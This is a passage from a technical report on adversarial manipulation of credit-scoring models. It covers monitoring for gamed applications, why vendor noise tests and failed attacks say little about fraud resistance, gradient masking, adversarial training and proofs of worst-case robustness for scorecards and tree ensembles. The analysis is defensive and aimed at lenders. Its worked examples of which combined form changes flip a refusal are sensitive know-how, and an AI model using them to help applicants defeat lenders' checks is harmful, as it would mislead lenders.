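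$$\sqrt{60{,}000\times0.03\times0.97}\approx42.$$

The attackers' 50 defaults are barely larger than this normal variation, and a small change in the economy could easily outweigh them.

The same 50 defaults would be obvious in a smaller group. If the lender had reason to examine a group of 500 borrowers that included all 50 attackers, it would expect 15 defaults and see about 64. Repayment data are therefore more useful for checking a suspicion than for raising one. A lender could check the default rate among borrowers who changed their application form before approval. It could also take borrowers with the same score and compare those whose income it confirmed with those whose income it did not. If the unconfirmed group defaults more often, some of its stated incomes are probably false, unless the way the lender chose whom to check explains the difference.

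Repayment data also contain nothing about attackers whom the lender refused, and they don't reveal applicants who overstate their income but repay anyway.

### The fraud scores that bureaus sell

Credit bureaus can see activity at many lenders, and two of them launched new fraud scores in the United States in 2026. The descriptions of these products below come from the bureaus themselves.

Equifax (2026) says that its Credit Abuse Risk score detects signs of loan stacking (quickly applying for several loans with no intention of repaying them) and credit washing (trying to remove accurate but negative information from a credit file). Lenders can use the score for early offers, full applications or existing loans. Equifax gives no detection or false-alarm rate in the announcement, but it offers lenders a test on their own historical data.

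TransUnion has launched one score for credit washing and another for synthetic identities, which combine real and invented personal details. According to Biometric Update's *TransUnion adds synthetic identity fraud, credit washing risk scores*, the company estimates that lenders' exposure to synthetic identity fraud was $2.4 billion in June 2026. It also says that people who had hidden a written-off debt through credit washing were 3.5 times as likely to have a newly opened account written off within a year. That figure measures how risky these borrowers are, not how many of them the score finds or how many honest people it flags.

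These products cover some of the gaps in a single lender's view. A loan-stacking score might flag someone who tries several lenders in a week, but it targets people who take out several loans and may not change after a few refusals. A credit-washing score addresses changes to the credit file, which the invented scorecard treats as impossible. A synthetic-identity score could make it harder for a ring to get extra queries by inventing applicants. None of the descriptions mentions a real person with an ordinary credit file who applies once and overstates their income.

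### Why most alerts are wrong

Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications, of which 50 are attacks. Its monitor detects 90% of the attacks and raises false alarms on 1% of the honest applications. That gives 45 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so the share of alerts that are right is

$$\frac{45}{45+1{,}000}\approx4\%.$$

The false alerts dominate because honest applications outnumber attacks by about 2,000 to one. Improving detection hardly changes this, but reducing false alarms does.

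| Attacks detected | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 45 | 1,000 | 4% |
| 100% | 1% | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| 20% | 5% | 10 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

The last row is close to the autoencoder's better results on the Twitter data against transfer attacks on important features, at the higher of its two false-alarm rates. A vendor that quotes only a detection rate has left out the false-alarm rate, which matters most here.

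A lender could act only when two monitors flag the same application. If both had the rates in the first row and made errors independently, about 40 attacks and 10 honest applications would trigger both, so 80% of these joint alerts would be correct. But their errors probably wouldn't be independent, because both might flag an honest self-employed applicant with an irregular income. And if one monitor detects repeated queries, a transfer attack that uses a single application will never trigger both.

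### What false alerts cost honest applicants

In the first example, about 1,000 of the flagged applicants have done nothing wrong. Some may have corrected a mistyped income, and others may have asked for a smaller loan after a refusal, which the lender may well want them to do. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) notes that honest queries can be unexpectedly similar, and a corrected loan application is almost certain to resemble the original. The original stateful detection method cancels the user's account after an alert, and a lender that did the equivalent could deny someone credit for fixing a typing error.

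The direction of a change gives the lender a little more evidence. An attacker makes changes that raise the score, but many honest corrections will also raise it. Although honest mistakes can help or hurt applicants, people are more likely to check their form after a refusal, and they have little reason to report an error that helped them.

People who correct their credit file face a similar risk. Equifax's score checks for a sudden, abnormal rise in disputes about unpaid accounts. The company says this doesn't limit consumers' right to correct inaccurate data, but it doesn't say how often the score flags people exercising that right. A victim of identity theft may need to dispute several accounts at once and could look much like someone washing their credit.

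The consequences of a false alert depend on how the lender responds. If it confirms the income of all 1,045 applicants flagged in the first example, at 20 per check, it spends about 21,000. If the checks expose all 45 attackers among them, each of whom would have kept a loan of 5,000, the lender avoids losing 225,000. Most of the honest applicants would only wait a little longer for a decision. If the lender instead refused everyone flagged, about 96 of every 100 people it turned away would be honest.

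## What vendors' robustness tests measure and where they mislead

Monitoring can only catch an attack that has already reached the lender. Before a model goes live, the lender has to rely on testing, and the test report often comes from the vendor. A vendor can call a model "robust" based on four quite different checks.

| Check | What the tester does | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Population-stability check | Compares recent applicants with those in the training data | Whether the mix of applicants has changed |
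| Sensitivity check | Changes one feature by a set amount | How far that feature moves the score |
| Noise test | Changes features at random | How the model copes with errors in its data |
| Attack-based test | Searches for changes that flip decisions | Whether the chosen attacks succeeded |

Only the last check involves anyone trying to beat the model. Some uses of the word "robustness" are broader still. *Machine Learning Robustness*, a guide from Canada's Vector Institute, lists five challenges in keeping a model robust: data quality, model decay, feature stability, the balance between precision and recall, and input perturbations. An attack on a credit model is a type of input perturbation.

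### Checks that don't look for attacks

For a population-stability check, the lender sorts applicants into bands, usually by score. If $p_k$ is the share of past applicants in band $k$ and $q_k$ the share of recent ones, the population stability index is

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_k (p_k-q_k)\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The index is zero when the two mixes match, and a common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as stable. Suppose 100,000 applicants fall evenly into ten score bands, and 50 attackers move from the band just below the cut-off to the band just above it. The index rises to about 0.000005. About 6,500 of the 10,000 people in the lower band would have to make the same move for the index to reach 0.1.

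The check is meant for slower, larger changes, such as a recession or a new type of customer. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (2024) covers data drift under ongoing monitoring and noisy inputs under the analysis of a model's results.

A sensitivity check comes closer to measuring robustness, but it can mislead if it reports each change separately. On the invented scorecard, one-unit changes in income, amount and time in job add 8, 6 and 4 points. The applicant who scores 607 needs 13 more points, so listing the three effects separately would make it look as if no change gets them approved, even though all three together add 18. A reader can add up the effects for a scorecard, but not for a tree ensemble, where the effect of one change may depend on another.

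### What the testing tools do

Very little is public about how vendors' credit models perform in robustness tests. Documentation for the testing tools is easier to find and gives some idea of what a vendor's report is likely to contain. Much of this documentation describes noise tests.

PiML is a Python toolbox for building and checking interpretable models, and its developers say several banks have adopted it since its launch in 2022. PiML's *Robustness* page describes a test that randomly changes every test record, runs the model on the changed data and recalculates a performance measure such as AUC or accuracy. The software repeats this ten times. It changes every feature unless the user selects specific ones, and it assumes the true outcome stays the same.

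PiML's default method adds normally distributed noise in proportion to each feature's standard deviation, which works poorly for incomes. In Niewzwaag and colleagues' Lending Club sample, incomes had a standard deviation of about 61,600 dollars. If the noise has half that standard deviation, about 7% of draws would give a borrower on 45,000 dollars a negative income. PiML's other method shifts a value's rank instead. At the same setting, it could move a borrower from the median income of 64,000 dollars to anywhere between 45,000 and 90,000, all plausible incomes. But it doesn't enforce links between features, so a changed loan amount will almost never match its instalment.

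H2O Model Validation, a commercial product, offers almost the same test. Its *Settings* page describes both methods and warns that the first can turn a whole number into an impossible value such as 1.2. ValidMind's *Evaluate the robustness of a machine learning model to noise* describes a third version, which adds noise to the numeric features and plots the decline in AUC. ValidMind presents its test as a way to see how a model handles incomplete or corrupted data, and H2O's overview, *Robustness*, describes much the same purpose. A lender can use any of the three to learn how mistyped forms affect its model, but the results are misleading when read as evidence about fraud.

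The AI Verify Foundation, a Singapore body that develops tests for AI systems, also offers an attack-based tool. It runs the boundary attack, one of the decision-based methods that Itzhakev and colleagues tried. The foundation's *Robustness Tests* page shows how to run it on a logistic regression with a sample credit dataset. However, according to its *Robustness Toolbox* page, the test was designed mainly for images, and results on tabular data need caution.

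The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a Python library, supports XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost as well as neural networks. It handles tabular data and includes tools for both attacking and certifying models. A lender therefore learns very little from a vendor's statement that it "tested the model with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox". The lender also needs to know which attack the vendor ran, which features the attack could change and whether the changed applications were valid.

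### Why random noise misses a deliberate change

Suppose a noise test changes the three form entries on the invented scorecard independently, each by a random amount spread evenly between one unit down and one unit up. The best possible draw adds 18 points, so a draw that adds at least 13 can fall short of the best by 5 points at most. If $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ are the shortfalls in income, amount and time in job, the draw gets the applicant approved only if

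$$8v_1+6v_2+4v_3\le5.$$

Each shortfall can be anything from 0 to 2, so the possible draws fill a cube with sides of 2. The successful ones fill a small pyramid in one corner, and their share of the cube is

$$\frac{1}{2^3}\times\frac{1}{6}\times\frac{5}{8}\times\frac{5}{6}\times\frac{5}{4}=\frac{125}{9216}\approx1.4\%.$$

Ten such draws would fail to produce an approval for this applicant about 87% of the time, but an attacker who makes all three changes in full succeeds every time.

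This is a generous version of the test. The examples on PiML's page set the noise to a tenth of a standard deviation. On this scorecard, that would typically move the score by

$$0.1\times\sqrt{8^2+6^2+4^2}\approx1.1\text{ points},$$

so a gain of 13 would be twelve times the typical movement and would practically never happen.

The gap widens with more features because random changes mostly cancel out, while an attacker can push every feature toward approval. If ten equally important features can each move by up to one unit, an attacker can still set all ten to their best values. If approval takes the same fraction of the maximum gain as before (13 out of 18), only about one random draw in 136,000 gains enough to be approved.

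PiML also has an option called "worst", which is easy to misread. It adds random noise to the test records that the model predicted worst (the worst 30% in the documentation's example). It doesn't look for the worst change to any record. An applicant whom the model correctly refused by a narrow margin may not be among the records it selects.

AUC, the usual performance measure, also misses part of the problem because it depends only on how the model ranks people. If every applicant on the invented scorecard overstated their income by one unit, every score would rise by 8 points. AUC would not change, but everyone who would otherwise have scored between 612 and 619 would be approved.

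Results from Niewzwaag and colleagues show how much AUC can miss. One of their four attacks, salt-and-pepper noise, is really a noise test because it pushes a tenth of the values to extremes without using the model. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves each changeable feature by a fixed amount in the direction that makes a defaulter look safer. DeepFool uses the gradient to look for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The table shows their effect on an ordinary logistic regression trained on Lending Club loans.

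| Change to the test loans | AUC | Defaulters correctly flagged | Loans flagged as defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.904 | 75.8% | 17,453 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0.861 | 73.7% | 18,817 |
| FGSM | 0.862 | 65.0% | 16,118 |
| DeepFool | 0.870 | 56.2% | 15,042 |

Noise and FGSM lowered AUC by the same amount, and DeepFool lowered it the least. Noise made the model flag more loans, so the main cost to a lender would be good customers turned away. DeepFool let through the most defaulters. A report that gives only the change in AUC would therefore rank DeepFool as the least damaging attack, even though it would be the most expensive for a lender.

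On loans from Prosper, even AUC showed a large gap between the effects of noise and the DeepFool attack. Noise lowered a neural network's AUC only from 0.698 to 0.690, which most readers would take as a pass. DeepFool lowered it to 0.545, not much better than guessing.

### What a failed attack proves

An attack-based test at least looks for the right thing, but the lender has to be careful about what follows from the result. Let $G$ be the largest gain in score that any allowed change can give an applicant:

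$$G=\max_{x'\in A(x)} s(x')-s(x).$$

An attack that finds a gain of $g$ proves only that $G$ is at least $g$. The lender needs an upper limit, because it wants to know that $G$ is below a certain level, which is 13 points for the applicant with a score of 607.

Suppose a vendor attacks the invented scorecard by changing one feature at a time and finds a best gain of 8 points. The vendor correctly reports that the attack failed. A second attack on the same model changes features in pairs and finds a gain of 14 points. Each result is a lower limit on the largest possible gain. Further attacks can raise that limit, but no number of failed attacks can establish an upper limit. That requires a worst-case bound, which covers every allowed change at once.

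An attack's success rate is a lower bound on the share of refused applicants who could be approved with allowed changes. If a vendor's attack gets 3% of refused test applicants approved, the true share could be 3% or 60%. Testing on more applicants measures that attack's success rate more precisely, but it doesn't rule out a better attack.

A vendor's white-box test doesn't rule out a stronger attack by an outsider, though vendors sometimes claim it does. The best white-box attack is at least as good as the best black-box attack, because an attacker who knows everything about the model can do whatever an outsider can. But a vendor runs a particular search program, which may be far weaker than the best white-box attack.

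Suppose one tree adds 15 points if stated income is above 32,000 and the amount requested is below 9,000. The applicant who scored 607 stated an income of 29,000 and asked for 10,000. Either change alone adds nothing, so a search that makes one change at a time and keeps only improvements stops immediately. Making both changes raises the score to 622. The tester could have read both thresholds in the tree, but the search never tried crossing both at once.

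### Gradient masking and tree models

Many white-box tests follow the model's gradient to search for input changes that fool it. Gradient masking occurs when such changes exist but the gradients are useless for finding them. The model then passes the test, but an attacker who searches another way can still fool it.

A vendor can mask a logistic regression's slope with one multiplication. The model computes a weighted sum $z$ and converts it to a probability $p$, whose slope with respect to feature $i$ is $p(1-p)b_i$. Suppose the lender approves applicants when $p$ is at least 0.5, which means $z$ is at least zero. For a refused applicant with $z=-2$, $p$ is about 0.12 and the slope is easy to measure. If the vendor multiplies $z$ by 100 before converting it, the sign of $z$ doesn't change, so every decision stays the same and the applicant still needs exactly the same change in income to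 be approved. But the applicant's probability falls to about $10^{-87}$, which the single-precision arithmetic common in machine learning rounds to zero. The slope becomes zero too, so an attack that relies on it has no direction to follow.

Tree ensembles produce this effect without any modification, because their gradient is already zero almost everywhere. *FraudBench*, the benchmark for financial models, treats the results of its gradient attack on XGBoost as unattacked scores, because the attack has no effect on a tree model. A vendor that ran the same attack on a boosted-tree model could accurately report a 0% success rate, but that result would not be evidence of robustness.

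Testers can try to get round this by estimating the slope from the model's outputs:

$$\frac{s(x+h)-s(x-h)}{2h}.$$

The result then depends on the step $h$. Suppose a forest adds points when stated income exceeds 32,000, and an applicant states 29,000. With a step of 1,000, the tester compares 28,000 with 30,000 and measures a slope of zero. With a step of 5,000, the tester compares 24,000 with 34,000 and finds the threshold. For a lender with a tree model, the step size therefore matters as much as which attack the tester used. RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's research arm, estimates gradients this way for a tree model in a tutorial, with a step setting of 5. It warns that the estimates are less accurate than true gradients and slow the search. Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's example notebook *Adversarial-Robustness-Toolbox for scikit-learn DecisionTreeClassifier* attacks an ensemble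 of separately trained classifiers with a different method that also needs only the model's outputs.

A white-box test may be weak if an attack with less access does better, as when a transferred attack fooled the Lending Club random forest more often than a direct one did. Gradient attacks usually work well on ordinary neural networks, so if they suddenly fail after the vendor adds a defence, that is also a reason to suspect the test.

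### How the rules of the test change the result

Even a strong search can give a misleading answer if the tester handles invalid applications badly. *FraudBench* measures this by running the same attack on the same model under different protocols. Protocol A doesn't enforce the data's validity rules. Protocol B uses the same altered records but throws out the invalid ones. Protocol C1 repairs each record after every step of the attack, for instance by recalculating the instalment. Protocol C2 adds to C1 by freezing every feature that the applicant doesn't control.

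For the main test on Lending Club loans, the researchers attacked a neural network with the gradient attack from *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, an improved version of C-PGD. The attack took ten steps and could change each feature by up to 0.1 standard deviations, which would be roughly $6,000 for income. They measured performance by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits data with few defaulters better than AUC does. About 20% of the loans defaulted, so a model that ranked borrowers at random would score about 0.20. The figures are averages over three runs, each with about 26,800 test loans.

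| Protocol | PR-AUC | Valid altered loans that flipped the decision |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.308 | – |
| A: rules ignored | 0.105 | 3.7 |
| B: invalid loans removed afterwards | 0.306 | 3.7 |
| C1: instalment recalculated during the attack | 0.105 | 2,071.0 |
| C2: only applicant-controlled features change as well | 0.105 | 2,832.3 |

A vendor that used protocol B could report that the attack had almost no effect, with 3.7 valid successes and a PR-AUC within 0.002 of normal. An attack on the same model with the same size limit, but with the rules built in, succeeded more than 700 times as often. It lowered the PR-AUC to 0.105, which is close to the lowest possible at this default rate, so the model must have ranked nearly all defaulters as safer than nearly all borrowers who repaid.

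Freezing the credit-file features probably made the attack more successful by stopping it from breaking other rules, such as the one that open accounts can't exceed total accounts. The attack could still flip loans using only the applicant-controlled features. Under C1, 73% of the flipped loans were valid, so the attack flipped about 2,830 loans in total, practically the same number as under C2.

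The same restriction had the opposite effect on a dataset of online card payments. Building in the rules raised the number of valid flips from 0 to 93.7, but freezing the features outside the fraudster's control cut it to 4.3. The model relied mostly on data that a fraudster can't change. A lender therefore can't assume that more realistic tests will always make its model look better, or always make it look worse.

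The protocol also changed which model came out best. The researchers compared a neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averaged the two with a logistic regression. They attacked all three with Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients and so works on trees.

| Data | Most robust under A | Most robust under B |
|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | XGBoost (0.179) | Ensemble (0.367) |
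| Online card payments | Neural network (0.109) | XGBoost (0.548) |
| Simulated card payments | XGBoost (0.109) | XGBoost (0.678) |
| Card payments without rules | XGBoost (0.774) | XGBoost (0.774) |

On the online payments data, XGBoost went from last place to first. But the protocol B figures may reflect ordinary accuracy more than robustness. The neural network's protocol B figures were within 0.003 of its unattacked PR-AUC on all three datasets that had rules. A lender that used protocol B to choose the most robust model would probably pick the most accurate one.

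The last row also doesn't show that XGBoost is safe on that data. Its PR-AUC was 0.774 under Square Attack but 0.002 under HopSkipJump, a decision-based attack. Random ranking would also give about 0.002, because only 0.17% of payments are fraudulent. The paper doesn't state how much HopSkipJump could change each record, so it may have made larger changes than Square Attack. The two attacks gave much closer results on the other datasets where the researchers ran both on XGBoost.

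The benchmark has several gaps that matter to lenders. The ranking comparison covers only protocols A and B. XGBoost by itself, the closest of the three models to what many lenders use, has no result under protocol C. The researchers didn't run the stronger combined attack or MoEvA2. Their limit on the size of changes doesn't reflect the money or effort an applicant would need to make them. The limit is also too small to change a category. An entry coded as 1 can fall only to 0.9 and its alternatives can rise only to 0.1, so the repair step used for card payments restores the original category. A "flip" is any change of prediction, so the 2,832.3 isn't strictly a count of refusals turned into approvals.

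### Training against attacks

A vendor whose model fails a test can use adversarial training, which means retraining the model on altered records with the correct labels. BGL BNP Paribas's overdraft model was an early example. In *FraudBench*, adversarial training raised the neural network's PR-AUC under protocol C2 on Lending Club loans from 0.105 to 0.316, slightly above the original model's unattacked score. A simpler defence, which clips any value more than three standard deviations from the average, had no effect, probably because the attack moves values by only a tenth of a standard deviation.

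But the researchers trained and tested the network on the same kind of attack. Niewzwaag and colleagues varied the training and test attacks separately. They trained three types of model on data in which 20% of the records were altered, then tested each model on every attack. The attacks included projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes 40 small steps instead of FGSM's single large one. The table gives the AUC of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, adapted here to tabular data.

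| Trained on | No attack | FGSM | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loans | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| Noise | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| All attacks mixed | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

Protection carried over almost completely between FGSM and PGD, which work in nearly the same way, but only partly from FGSM to DeepFool. It didn't carry over at all between gradient attacks and noise. A model trained on noise was no better against FGSM than an ordinary one, so if a vendor trains a model on random errors and then repeats its noise test, the improved result won't show that the model resists fraud any better.

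The transformer trained on FGSM ranked borrowers much better under attack (0.980) than without it. The researchers explain that FGSM shifts the changeable features by a fixed amount, and the model learns to recognise the shift. The attack seems to have altered only the defaulters, because each model approved the same share of good loans with and without it. The model could therefore identify defaulters by the shift itself.

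A real attacker could avoid this by making a smaller change or by leaving the application alone, which is always allowed and would have kept the AUC at 0.901. The model's true worst-case AUC can't be higher than that, so the 0.980 under the test attack is proof that the attack was poor. In any vendor's report, if a model does better under attack than without it, the attack didn't find the worst change.

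It is also unclear how strong the attacks were. The paper describes one test set for each attack but doesn't say whether the researchers recalculated the altered loans for each retrained model. If they reused loans altered to fool an ordinary model, they didn't test the retrained models against attacks designed for them.

Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced results, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. The overall pattern was the same on the Prosper loans, but the gains varied a lot. Training on FGSM raised the neural network's AUC under that attack from 0.588 to 0.811, but the transformer's only from 0.643 to 0.712. Some results also shifted between sets of runs on the same data. An ordinary neural network flagged 75% of defaulters under DeepFool in the main results, but 64% in the appendix, which averages over several ways of splitting the data. A vendor's report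 based on a single run could easily be off by that much.

*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) isn't reliable enough to use. It reports that an attack raised a loan portfolio's expected losses by about 5% and that adversarial training reduced the damage, but it doesn't name its dataset, so a lender can't check the result. One entry in its reference list also still has a placeholder where the cited paper's number should be.

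Niewzwaag and colleagues tested no tree models. Their gradient attacks wouldn't have worked directly on trees, and the attacks also ignored links between features. For tree ensembles, the best evidence is still the random forest from 2021 that became much harder to fool with MoEvA2 after retraining. That forest, too, was tested only against the attack it was trained on.

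## How a worst-case bound is proved

A worst-case bound is a proven upper limit on $G$, the largest gain in score that any allowed change can give an applicant. If the applicant scores $s(x)$ and the cut-off is $t$, the refusal is safe whenever

$$s(x)+G<t.$$

If the proven upper bound on an applicant's score is below the cut-off, no allowed change can raise the score that far, even if the attacker has a perfect copy of the model, a hundred substitutes or an unlimited query budget. The lender doesn't need to know how well attacks transfer or how many queries they take, as long as its list of allowed changes is right.

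The work needed to calculate $G$, or a bound on it, depends on the type of model. A scorecard takes one line of arithmetic, while a solver can run for more than a day on a large tree ensemble.

### Scorecards

A scorecard's score is a weighted sum, so changing an application from $x$ to $x'$ moves it by $\sum_i w_i(x'_i-x_i)$. If the applicant can move feature $i$ by at most $\delta_i$ in either direction, that feature can add at most $|w_i|\delta_i$ points. The largest possible gain is therefore

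$$G=\sum_{i\in M}|w_i|\,\delta_i,$$

where $M$ is the set of applicant-controlled features. The limit is exact, because an applicant reaches it by moving every feature as far as allowed in the direction that helps.

On the invented scorecard, changing each of the three form entries by up to half a unit adds at most $0.5\times(8+6+4)=9$ points. The applicant who starts at 607 can therefore reach at most 616, still below the 620 cutoff. Changing each entry by one unit can add 18 points and raise the score to 625, which would reverse the refusal. The applicant starts 13 points below the cutoff, so the break-even change is 13/18, or about 0.72, of a unit on each entry.

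If the applicant can change only $k$ features, the lender adds up only the $k$ largest terms.

The gain is the same for every applicant with the same ranges, so the lender can tell from the score alone which refusals are safe. Refusals with scores below 611 are safe against half-unit changes, and those with scores below 602 are safe against one-unit changes.

The calculation also works in reverse, which is useful because a lender sees only the submitted application, not the truthful one. If the submitted application scores 638 or more, the truthful one would also have reached the cut-off, even if the applicant had improved all three entries by one unit. Only approvals between 620 and 637 could depend on such changes, so the lender could concentrate its income checks there.

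Logistic regression works the same way if the lender does the calculation on $z$, before the model converts it to a probability. Multiplying $z$ by 100 can make a gradient attack fail, but it doesn't affect the proof, because the possible gain and the distance to the cut-off both grow 100-fold.

The fast gradient sign method makes exactly the changes that the formula describes, so it probably found the worst case for its range on the ordinary logistic regression that Niewzwaag and colleagues tested. DeepFool got more defaulters approved by the same model, so it must have made larger changes to at least some features.

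### Monotone models and linked features

A model is monotone in a feature if moving that feature in one direction never lowers the score. Common boosting software, including XGBoost, can enforce this during training. A lender might require, for example, that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score.

Suppose the model is monotone in every applicant-controlled feature and each feature's range is independent of the others. Moving an allowed application's features, one at a time, to the most favourable end of their ranges then never lowers the score, so the application with every feature at that end has the highest score of any allowed application. The lender can find $G$ by running the model once on that application, even if the model has hundreds of trees.

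This also handles the tree from the last section that adds 15 points only if stated income is above 32,000 and the amount requested is below 9,000. If the ranges allow an income of 33,000 and an amount of 8,500, the lender scores that combination directly and gets 622. Some features, such as loan purpose, have no natural direction. If there are 12 possible purposes, the lender runs the model once for each and takes the highest score.

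Linked features complicate this, because the most favourable values in each feature's range may not be possible together. For the earlier loan of 10,000 over 36 months, with an instalment of 332, the analyst might let the amount fall to 9,000 and the instalment fall separately to 250, a combination no applicant could submit. If that combination scores below the cut-off, the refusal is safe, because the ranges also include every valid application. If it reaches the cut-off, the lender still doesn't know whether a valid application could.

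A tighter method sets ranges only for the values the applicant enters and calculates the rest from those values. Monotonicity then has to hold for the combined effect of each entered value, both directly on the score and through the calculated values. A 60-month term cuts the original instalment to 222, which may raise the score, but the model may also deduct points for long loans. A lender that offers only 36-month and 60-month terms can check both.

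### Exact verification of tree ensembles

If a tree ensemble isn't monotone, a change that adds points in one tree may subtract them in another, so the best combination of changes could be anywhere. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) proved that even deciding whether any input gets a positive output is NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast for every ensemble.

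They nevertheless solved many cases exactly by turning the ensemble into a mixed-integer linear programme, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Each question in the trees gets such a variable, which is 1 if the answer is yes. Because an income below 30,000 is also below 32,000, the programme includes the rule

$$p_{\text{income}<30{,}000}\le p_{\text{income}<32{,}000}.$$

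Further rules make sure that an application reaches exactly one end point in each tree, and that this end point matches the answers leading to it. A final rule requires the combined score from all the trees to reach the cut-off.

A solver then looks for the smallest change that satisfies every rule. It splits the problem into cases and drops a case when even an optimistic estimate of the change needed is no smaller than the smallest change found so far. If the solver finishes, it has either found the smallest successful change or proved that there is none. A refusal is safe if the smallest successful change is larger than the allowed limit.

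The lender can measure the size of a change as the largest move in any feature, the total of all moves, the number of features changed, or the sum of fixed weights assigned to the changed features. The programme can also include links between features. For instance, if ten yes-or-no features record the purpose of a loan, one equation ensures that exactly one of them is "yes".

Kantchelian and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten 2s and 6s. An ensemble of 1,000 boosted trees and a random forest of 80 deeper trees each classified about 99.8% of test images correctly, but they were the easiest to fool of the seven models compared. The researchers also retrained a boosted ensemble to resist attacks. The solver had not finished analyzing it after a day, so they reported the best attack found within an hour, which does not prove a worst-case bound.

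### When few features can change

Credit applications may be easier to verify than these results suggest. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) showed that exact verification takes a manageable time when the number of features is small, even if there are many trees. A lender can hold the credit file fixed, so only the features the applicant controls count toward that number.

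Suppose an applicant can change three features, and the trees contain 50 different thresholds for each feature within its allowed range. The thresholds divide each range into 51 intervals, and the score stays the same as long as every feature remains in its interval. There are $51^3=132{,}651$ combinations of intervals, and the lender can score them all. Even with 300 thresholds per feature, there would be only about 27 million. The lender can also discard combinations that contain no valid application, such as those where no values satisfy the instalment formula.

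This approach quickly becomes impractical as features are added. The overdraft model at BGL BNP Paribas had 16 changeable features. With ten thresholds each, there would be about $4.6\times10^{16}$ combinations.

### Faster bounds that may leave some cases undecided

Chen and colleagues also found a much faster method that gives an upper limit on the score. It discards every end point that the allowed changes can't reach, then adds up the highest remaining value in each tree. This limit may be higher than the true maximum, because the highest-value end points in two trees may require different answers to the same question.

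Suppose the fixed features give an applicant 600 points, and three trees add the rest:

| Tree | Points | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | Amount requested below 9,000 |
| B | 7 | Amount requested above 9,500 |
| C | 5 | Stated income above 32,000 |

The applicant asks for 10,000 and states an income of 29,000, so only tree B adds points and the score is 607. Adding the best value from each tree gives a limit of 624, which is above the cut-off, so the method can't yet prove that the refusal is safe. It then combines trees A and B. No amount is both below 9,000 and above 9,500, so the two trees can't both add points, and the most they can add is 12. This lowers the limit to 617, which proves that the refusal is safe. The method keeps combining trees until the limit is low enough or time runs out.

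The table compares the faster method with the exact one on safe distance, which is how far every feature can move without changing the decision. It shows the average time per record and how much of the true safe distance the faster method could prove.

| Data | Trees | Exact method | Faster method | Safe distance proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 0.012 seconds | 0.001 seconds | 99% |
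| Diabetes | 20 | 0.061 seconds | 0.018 seconds | 86% |
| Web spam | 100 | 47 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 66% |
| Particle physics | 300 | 68 minutes | 1.3 seconds | 79% |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s | 1,000 | 23 seconds | 0.6 seconds | 81% |

At the speeds in the particle physics row, checking 10,000 refused applicants one after another would take about 15 months with the exact method and less than four hours with the faster one. The price is a range of changes for which the lender gets no answer. In that row, the method can't decide about changes between 79% and 100% of the true safe distance. (Because the exact method was so slow there, the researchers ran it on only 50 records instead of 500.)

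*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) describes Veritas, a search that gives upper and lower limits on a model's maximum score and tightens them as it runs. It chooses a leaf in one tree, then a compatible leaf in each following tree. For each tree it hasn't reached, it adds the highest value still compatible with its choices, so its estimate is never too low. The highest estimate among the combinations still being searched is therefore an upper limit. A less cautious version of the search completes combinations quickly, and the best of these gives a lower limit and an input that reaches it.

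A lender can stop as soon as both limits are on the same side of the cut-off. If they are 612 and 618, the refusal is safe. If they are 621 and 640, the search has found a successful attack. If they are 615 and 630, the search needs more time.

Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with Chen and colleagues' method on 2,160 random problems for each of four datasets, using ensembles of 25 to 500 trees and a 30-second time limit. Veritas found the exact answer three to five times as often. On three datasets, its upper and lower limits differed by at most half the upper limit in more than 95% of cases. The older method achieved this in 3–11% of cases across all four datasets. However, a gap of half the upper limit can still be wide. If the best possible gain is between 10 and 20 points, the lender doesn't know whether an applicant can gain 13.

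*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) found that verification took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mainly on the dataset. Times grew exponentially with model size, and random forests took about ten times as long as boosted trees. The boosted models were also less robust, so a model that is quick to verify isn't necessarily safer.

### Covering future applicants

A proof for one applicant does not apply to the next one unless the model is a scorecard, where the largest gain is the same for everyone. To cover future applicants in a tree ensemble, the lender has to search over every possible starting application as well as every allowed change. Veritas can do this by treating the original and changed applications as a pair and searching for the largest difference between their scores.

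In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) try to measure how widespread the problem is. Their tool, XCount, divides all possible inputs into regions with the same output, then estimates how many of these regions contain an input whose output could move by more than a set amount if the chosen features changed. It is designed to come within 10% of the true count with at least 90% probability.

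In tests on ensembles of 10 to 100 trees, XCount counted only changes that cross a single threshold. It solved 1,552 of 3,194 problems within 30 minutes each, more than twice as many as the next best tool. When an ensemble's trees contained more than 400 different questions, it solved fewer than half the problems. None of the ten datasets concerned lending. The count also gives equal weight to parts of the input space with no applicants, so a lender couldn't use it to estimate how many real applicants could cheat.

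### Randomised smoothing

Another approach, randomised smoothing, changes how the lender makes decisions so that they are easier to prove safe. The lender makes many copies of an application, adds random noise to the features the applicant controls, runs the model on each copy and follows the majority decision.

Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the model refuses a share $p$ of the copies, where $p$ is more than half. The majority decision then stays the same for every change shorter than

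$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

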